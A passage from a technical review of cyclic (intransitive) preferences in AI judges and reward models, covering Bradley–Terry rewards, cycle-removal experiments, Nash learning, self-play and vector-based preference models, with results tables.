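| Red | | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Blue | 0.6 | | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Green | 0.0 | 0.4 | | 0.2 |

Blue beats both other colours, but red has the highest average because every voter prefers it to green. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, although 60% of voters prefer blue.

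The researchers drew 2,048 comparisons from these voters, trained a reward model on them and used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. After training, Gemma chose red almost every time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with only red and blue, it almost always chose blue. Adding green to the data reversed the choice between red and blue, although no voter's preference between the two had changed.

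In a third experiment, three voters had rankings that formed a cycle, so each colour beat another by two votes to one. The trained policy always chose green. The three rewards should have been equal, but with about 680 comparisons per pair, the observed win rates would typically be off by about two percentage points. That is enough to give one colour a slightly higher reward, and reinforcement learning can then train the policy to choose that colour every time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that a stronger penalty or stopping early would reduce this effect, but only by keeping the policy closer to the original model.

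These experiments measure what happens to a trained policy, but they use only one prompt, three one-word answers and artificial votes. Real training involves many prompts and answers that are rarely repeated.

The researchers describe the reversal as a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but their condition differs from Luce's axiom. It comes from voting theory and requires a method of combining votes to decide between red and blue using only how voters rank those two. Luce's axiom is about how the chooser responds to a menu. Every comparison in this experiment involved only two colours, so no menu effect could have influenced the data. If a randomly chosen voter had seen all three colours, the odds of blue over red would still have been 3 to 2.

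If a judge's pairwise choices follow the product rule, a single set of rewards fits its preferences. Given enough comparisons, adding more answers to the data then doesn't change the reward difference between two answers already there. The judge's preference between two answers may still change when it is shown a third, but this affects training only if the judge sees three or more answers at once, as when it ranks a whole group.

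### Do more answers make cycles inevitable?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, for any fixed number of annotators (three or more), the chance of having no cycle shrinks exponentially towards zero as the number of answers grows. Dong and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators.

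The simplest version assumes that each annotator independently ranks all the answers at random. With three annotators, the majority preferences among any three answers form a cycle with probability 1/18. If we divide 300 answers into 100 separate groups of three, the chance that no group has a cycle is (17/18)^100, or 0.3%.

The more general version allows some answers to be better than others. Each answer has a positive weight, and the weights stay within fixed bounds as the number of answers grows. An annotator builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next answer with probability proportional to its weight.

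Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. This is true of a small panel's majority preferences, which can form cycles that no reward can match. But in their model, a randomly chosen annotator prefers one answer to another with odds equal to the ratio of the answers' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, so a reward equal to the logarithm of an answer's weight would reproduce every preference probability. The cycles appear because the panel is a small sample. If the weights differ and the set of answers is fixed, adding annotators would eventually remove the cycles.

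The theorem doesn't apply directly to a single AI judge. It requires at least three annotators, each with a consistent ranking, and the preferences of one such annotator never form a cycle. An AI judge compares each pair separately and may have no consistent ranking. A panel of three or more judges is a closer match, but the theorem assumes independent annotators, and AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

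### Comparing answers from one model

In reinforcement learning, the answers being compared often come from the same policy. Judges are least consistent on these comparisons, as the hard set of the Sage test showed.

This doesn't necessarily cause much harm. If two answers are almost equally good, preferring the wrong one makes little difference. Random mistakes also push the policy in different directions on different prompts, so they partly cancel out. A consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, always pushes it in the same direction, even though it never produces a cycle.

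Some training methods amplify small differences in reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) collects several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a judge barely distinguishes the answers, this step can turn random variation in its verdicts into a training signal of the usual size.

Near-copies can also distort rewards when the judge is not confused. Suppose A′ is a corrected version of A and beats it 80% of the time, but each beats a dissimilar answer B 50% of the time. If the data contains only A′ and B, they get equal rewards. Adding A raises the average win rate of A′ and therefore its reward, so the Bradley–Terry model now predicts that A′ beats B 60% of the time instead of 50%.

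Bakshi and colleagues point out that reward models often learn from a mixture of comparisons between answers from one policy and comparisons between answers from different models. Their Chatbot Arena results suggest that a single scale may not fit both, but they did not test this in reward models.

### Experiments that remove cycles

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Voting with the Graph*. They trained policies with and without cycles in the judge's verdicts. They first measured how common cycles are on RewardBench 2, which has four answers per prompt. Depending on the judge, 5% to 9% of prompts had at least one cycle (5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2). If there are no ties, a prompt with a cycle has one or two cyclic triples out of four, so these figures correspond to roughly 1% to 4% of triples. The rate may be higher for answers from a single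 policy.

Their method orders the answers mainly by wins minus losses and discards every verdict that contradicts the order. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. For example, suppose a judge's verdicts on five answers follow the order A, B, C, D, E, except that it prefers E to B. By win rate, B ties with C and D ties with E. Discarding E's win over B gives rewards of 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3, which restores the full order.

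The method works less well on a simple cycle of three answers. Each answer has one win and one loss, so the judge's verdicts provide no reason to prefer any of them. Discarding one verdict still puts them in an arbitrary order, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Win rates would give all three the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-32B judged Qwen3-14B's answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the policy with GRPO. They ran each version five times and tested the results on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

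| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 | 0.5 |
| Win rates | 51.6 | 1.0 |
| Random choice of verdicts to remove | 51.6 | 0.9 |
| Suspect verdicts reversed | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 | 1.0 |
| Verdicts that cause cycles removed | 52.9 | 1.1 |

Removing cycles raised the score by 1.3 points compared with using win rates. With five runs each, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. But the method also did better with each of four judging prompts, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, so a small improvement is likely.

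The improvement may not come from removing cycles. HodgeRank keeps every verdict and uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best fit the verdicts. When the judge compares every pair, each score is proportional to the answer's wins minus its losses, so after GRPO's rescaling HodgeRank should give the same rewards as win rates, except where the two methods treat ties differently. Yet it scored 0.9 points higher than win rates and only 0.4 points below the method that removes cycles. Chance or the handling of ties could explain much of the improvement.

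Removing cycles gave a score of 8.06 on the first turn of MT-Bench, compared with 7.58 for win rates, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. But Elo ratings, which, like win rates, keep the verdicts that form cycles, reached 7.87. In a second experiment, with Qwen3-8B and a different training method, removing cycles raised the Arena-Hard score by only 0.6 points over win rates and slightly lowered the WritingBench score.

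Verdicts from the four judging prompts also weren't more accurate when they contained fewer cycles. The prompt with the fewest cycles (2.3%) had the lowest accuracy (76.8%), and the one with the most cycles (6.7%) had the highest (85.7%). Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that cautious prompts produce more ties, which leave fewer preferences to form cycles. Policies trained on win rates from these two prompts scored 51.6 and 50.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

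Consistency alone didn't make a good training signal either. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with an existing reward model, whose preferences can never form a cycle. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B scored 50.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 51.9 when trained on the judge's win rates. The comparison is confounded because the judge was four times the size of the reward model and the training methods differed.

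### Other training evidence

The TrustJudge study by Wang and colleagues tested how finer scores affect training. Compared with ordinary five-point scores, they raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B. With length control, these gains shrank to 1.4 and 1.7 points, so more than half of the improvement may have come from longer answers. Neither kind of score contains cycles, so the experiment can't show whether cycles are harmful.

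Yu and colleagues' filtering method, ELSPR, removed cycles, but they used the filtered verdicts to train judges rather than a policy.

Developers of reward models also filter their data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to preferences that are partly intransitive. Before the final training, it uses two reward models to find verdicts that conflict with the rest, then keeps some and reverses others. A check found 86% agreement for the verdicts it kept and 92% for those it reversed. This suggests that many of the conflicting verdicts were mistakes, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from removing cycles and how much from correcting ordinary errors.

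## Can training do without a single reward?

When preferences form a cycle, a single reward can only score the answers as equal or break the cycle arbitrarily. It can also score an answer above one that beats it in a direct comparison. Several newer methods avoid both problems by training on the pairwise preferences themselves. They look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists, even when the preferences form cycles. Models trained this way have sometimes improved, but there is little evidence that they improved because the methods can represent cycles.

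### A game between two policies

Suppose two policies answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. Let P(π, π′) be the probability that an answer from π beats one from π′, averaged over prompts. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for the policy that achieves

max over π of [min over π′ of P(π, π′)].

Each policy's score is its win rate against its toughest opponent, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest score. No policy can score above one half, because an opponent that copies it will win half the time. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that some policy reaches one half. When both players use such a policy, neither can do better by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

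To solve a small game, we only need to test a policy against opponents that always give the same answer, because its win rate against a mixture of answers is an average of its win rates against those opponents.

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.6 each, and a policy gives these answers with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent that always answers A, the policy's win rate is

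0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6c = 0.5 + 0.1(c − b).

This is at least one half only if c ≥ b. Reaching one half against an opponent that always answers B requires a ≥ c, and against one that always answers C it requires b ≥ a. All three conditions hold only if a, b and c are equal, so the solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

Suppose that A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time, as in the three-model leaderboard. A is the Condorcet winner, so a policy that always answers A wins at least half the time against any opponent. A policy that answers B or C with total probability q has a win rate of only 0.5 − 0.01q against A. Always answering A is therefore the only solution, whereas a single reward would favour B, which has a much higher average win rate.

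The same argument works for any Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues proved that, if there are no ties, the solution mixes answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that any such mix includes at least three answers.

### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. A lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing each option, and it is maximal if no other lottery beats it on average in majority votes. Kreweras described the idea in 1965, and Fishburn developed it in 1984. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning leads to a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two options choose at random.

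They also trained Gemma 2 2B this way on their simulated votes about colours. Unlike the policy trained on a reward model, it almost always chose blue, the Condorcet winner, whether or not green was an option. With the cyclic votes, it chose each colour about a third of the time.

Maximal lotteries can violate monotonicity, the requirement that moving an option up in people's rankings never lowers its probability, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. In a three-answer cycle like the one above, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. If A's win rate against B rises from 0.6 to 0.7, A's probability falls from 33% to 25%, and C's rises to 50%. C gains because B is the only answer that beats it, and a stronger A makes B a worse choice.

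Mixing can make the result less sensitive to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. A policy trained to maximise a single reward would always give one answer, and a small change in the groups' sizes would switch it to another.

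This stability disappears when there are only two answers. Kim and colleagues point out that if slightly more than half of people prefer one answer, Nash learning always picks it, just as training on a single reward would. A tiny shift in opinion can change an answer's probability from 0 to 1.

### Nash learning and self-play

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that the first is better. A developer can build one by training an AI judge further on human verdicts. With unlimited data, the model's estimate for two answers doesn't depend on which other answers are in the data, whereas a reward does. But if the data don't include comparisons of those two answers, the estimate is still a guess.

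The next step is to find the equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this approach to slightly earlier theoretical work. The simplest method is self-play, in which the policy competes against itself. After each round, the probability of each answer y changes according to

new π(y) ∝ π(y) × e^(η × P(y, π)),

where P(y, π) is the probability that y beats a random answer from the current policy and η controls the size of the step. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses this rule, estimating each win rate from a sample of answers. According to *RSPO* (2025), most self-play methods follow the same template.

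Cycles make self-play unstable. Suppose that in the 0.6 cycle the policy answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Against this policy, A wins 50% of comparisons, B 47.5% and C 52.5%, so C becomes more common. B then becomes more common because it beats C, and A follows because it beats B. The policy can keep circling the equilibrium, an equal mix of the three, without reaching it. The average of all past policies does approach the equilibrium, but using that average would require storing every version of a large model.

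Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, avoids this by having the policy compete against a blend of itself and the original model. The game also penalises moving away from the original model, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Munos and colleagues proved that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of this penalised game, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method whose latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the game without the penalty.

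Munos and colleagues tested 12 versions of their approach on text summarisation, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version's summaries beat those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model 59.8% of the time. Self-play won 48.9% of its comparisons with that policy, and five of the 12 versions won more than half. They say the experiment doesn't show which approach is better, partly because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality.

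The results also suggest that cycles hardly mattered here. The best Nash-MD version beat all 13 other policies, making it the Condorcet winner. Three other policies did form a cycle: the ordinary policy beat self-play, self-play beat another Nash-MD version, and that version beat the ordinary policy. But the three win rates were only 1.1, 0.1 and 0.1 percentage points above 50%.

### A vector for each answer

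A preference model that reads two answers together is expensive to run on many pairs, and its estimate can depend on their order. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each answer a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single reward. In the simplest version, answer i has two numbers, x_i and y_i, and the log-odds that i beats j are

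s(i, j) = x_i y_j − y_i x_j.

This score is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two answers only reverses its sign. The probabilities of the two outcomes therefore add up to one.

The following vectors represent a cycle. They have length 1 and point in three directions, 120 degrees apart.

| Answer | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.866 |

For A against B, the score is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866, which corresponds to a 70% chance that A wins. The scores for B against C and C against A are also 0.866, so each answer beats the next 70% of the time.

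If y is 1 for every answer, the score becomes x_i − x_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Longer vectors add more terms of the same form, and enough terms can represent any set of pairwise preferences. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to a generalisation of expected-utility theory that allows cycles.

Zhang and colleagues tested the vector model on artificial cycles, which they made by comparing different pairs of answers on different criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness. The model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly in all four data sets, while a single reward predicted 50.0% to 62.9% correctly. They describe the single reward as no better than random guessing, but its best possible result was 66.7%, because no ranking can match more than two of the three preferences in a cycle.

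The vector model also did better on RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with Gemma 2B and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama 3.1 8B. RewardBench has only two answers per prompt, so it contains no cycles to learn. The improvement must come from something else, such as the model's greater flexibility.

When Zhang and colleagues used the two kinds of model to train policies, the vector model gave the higher AlpacaEval win rate in all 12 comparisons. But it also led to longer answers, and with length control its win rate was lower in 10 of the 12.

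### Separating rankings from cycles

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (May 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues pointed out that two-number vectors cannot represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. An answer's vector beats only vectors less than half a turn away in one direction. The members of a cycle must surround the centre, so some always fall outside that half-circle. Four-number vectors can solve the problem. The researchers argue that longer vectors can still fail on some cycles, but their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, and a different arrangement might allow an answer that beats them all.

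Their solution is to add an ordinary reward:

s(i, j) = (r_i − r_j) + (x_i y_j − y_i x_j).

The first part represents a ranking, and the second part represents cycles. Suppose A, B and C keep the vectors above and each have a reward of 0, while a better answer D has a reward of 2. With vectors of length 1, the second part can lower D's log-odds against any of the three by at most 1. Those log-odds are then at least 1, so D beats each of them at least 73% of the time.

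The two parts separate cleanly only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the part meant to represent only cycles also gave some answers a general advantage.

Huang and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a cycle of three answers and a fourth answer that beat them all. The hybrid model learned to recognise the best answer faster than a four-number vector model and ended up more accurate. The two-number model failed to learn the cycle.

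They then trained all three kinds of model on the same data and tested them on RewardBench 2.

| Base model | Single reward | Best vector model | Best hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The vector model's large advantage on the original RewardBench did not carry over. The hybrid model's lead is small, and removing parts of its design sometimes improved the average. Huang and colleagues emphasise its results on questions with several correct answers. All scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, which suggests the category has 102 questions. If so, the Llama hybrid's lead of 0.98 points over the single reward is a difference of one question.

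The hybrid model also produced better policies. With Gemma 2B as the base for each preference model, the policy trained on the hybrid scored 46.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 42.1% for the vector model and 40.9% for the single reward. For a stronger policy, Gemma 2 9B, self-play with the hybrid raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 38.4% to 52.2%. Self-play with a single reward raised it to 48.8%, about three-quarters of that gain.

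These policies also used a new training schedule that changes the weights of the two parts over three rounds. In round t, the ranking part has weight 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part has weight 1 − λ/√t. The table shows these weights for different values of λ, along with the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates of the resulting policies.

| λ | Weight on the ranking part | Weight on the cyclic part | Win rate |
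|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.90% |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.62% |
| 2 | 3, 2.41, 2.15 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.15% |
| −1 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.66% |

The best schedule ignored cycles in the first round and gave them less than half their normal weight after that. With λ = 2, training rewarded the opposite of the learned cyclic preferences in every round, yet the win rate was only half a point lower than with equal weights. The extra weight on the ranking may have offset some of the harm, and differences this small could be due to chance. Still, the results give little sign that learning the cycles improved the policy.

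### Learning the judge's mistakes

A cycle in a preference model's pairwise probabilities could come from a real conflict between values or from a flaw in the judge, and the probabilities alone don't show which. Giving each of the three answers a third of the time may be a fair compromise if people disagree about what matters, but if the judge is wrong, the same policy often gives bad answers.

Suppose A is one unit better than B, B is one unit better than C, and the judge has the strong position bias from the earlier example, which gives the first answer a bonus of 4. Suppose also that the developer always shows A before B, B before C, and C before A.

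| | Fixed order | Both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.993 | 0.520 |
| B over C | 0.993 | 0.520 |
| C over A | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Equilibrium policy | A 36%, B 28%, C 36% | always A |
| Answer with the highest single reward | A | A |

With the fixed order, the equilibrium policy gives the worst answer as often as the best one, but a single reward still ranks A first. Averaging over both orders fixes this for the equilibrium policy too. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also warn that developers need to deal with position bias before using these methods.

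A vector model doesn't take the order of the answers as input, so balancing their order in the training data would remove this bias on average. But if the judge compares each pair only once, the order can still create cycles by chance. Balancing also doesn't correct other errors, such as shifting criteria, which a developer would have to investigate separately.

Mistaken cycles may do little harm if they mostly involve answers of similar quality, because mixing such answers lowers quality only slightly. The example above shows that this isn't guaranteed.

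### Do real preferences need more than one number?

Bakshi and colleagues tested whether models that can represent cycles predict human votes on Chatbot Arena better than the Bradley–Terry model. They fitted several flexible models, including one with four extra parameters for each language model, and tested them on held-out votes. None reduced the average prediction loss by more than about 0.02%. On pairs of language models that were missing from the training data, the flexible models did worse.

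This is good evidence that a leaderboard based on human votes doesn't need to represent cycles. It is weaker evidence about training, because averaging over prompts can hide cycles on individual prompts, and because the votes came from people, not AI judges. Results may also vary with the data. Lee and Chen (2025) report in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* that a similar model outperformed Bradley–Terry on both simulated and real comparisons.

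Defenders can also argue that the game is useful even when preferences have no cycles. It selects the Condorcet winner when a single reward would choose a different answer, as in the colour experiment. As with leaderboards, this only helps if the developer wants majorities to decide, however narrow.

Liu, Long and colleagues make a different argument, that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences by mixing answers. In their model of a panel with a fixed number of annotators, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n answers. Like their result about cycles, this depends on the panel being small.

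### The cost in computation

Comparing every pair of answers takes much more computation as the number of answers grows. For five answers to a prompt, a reward model processes each answer once, while a pairwise preference model needs 20 comparisons to cover every pair in both orders. For 50 answers, the reward model needs 50 runs and the pairwise model needs 2,450. Vector and hybrid models avoid the extra runs because they also process each answer once, then calculate all the preferences from the vectors.

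Self-play has other drawbacks that vectors don't remove. The policy must generate new answers in every round, whereas DPO can learn from a fixed set of comparisons. Huang and colleagues generated five answers per prompt in each of three rounds. Nash-MD doesn't need to store past policies, but it must run both the current policy and the original model to generate the opponent's answers.
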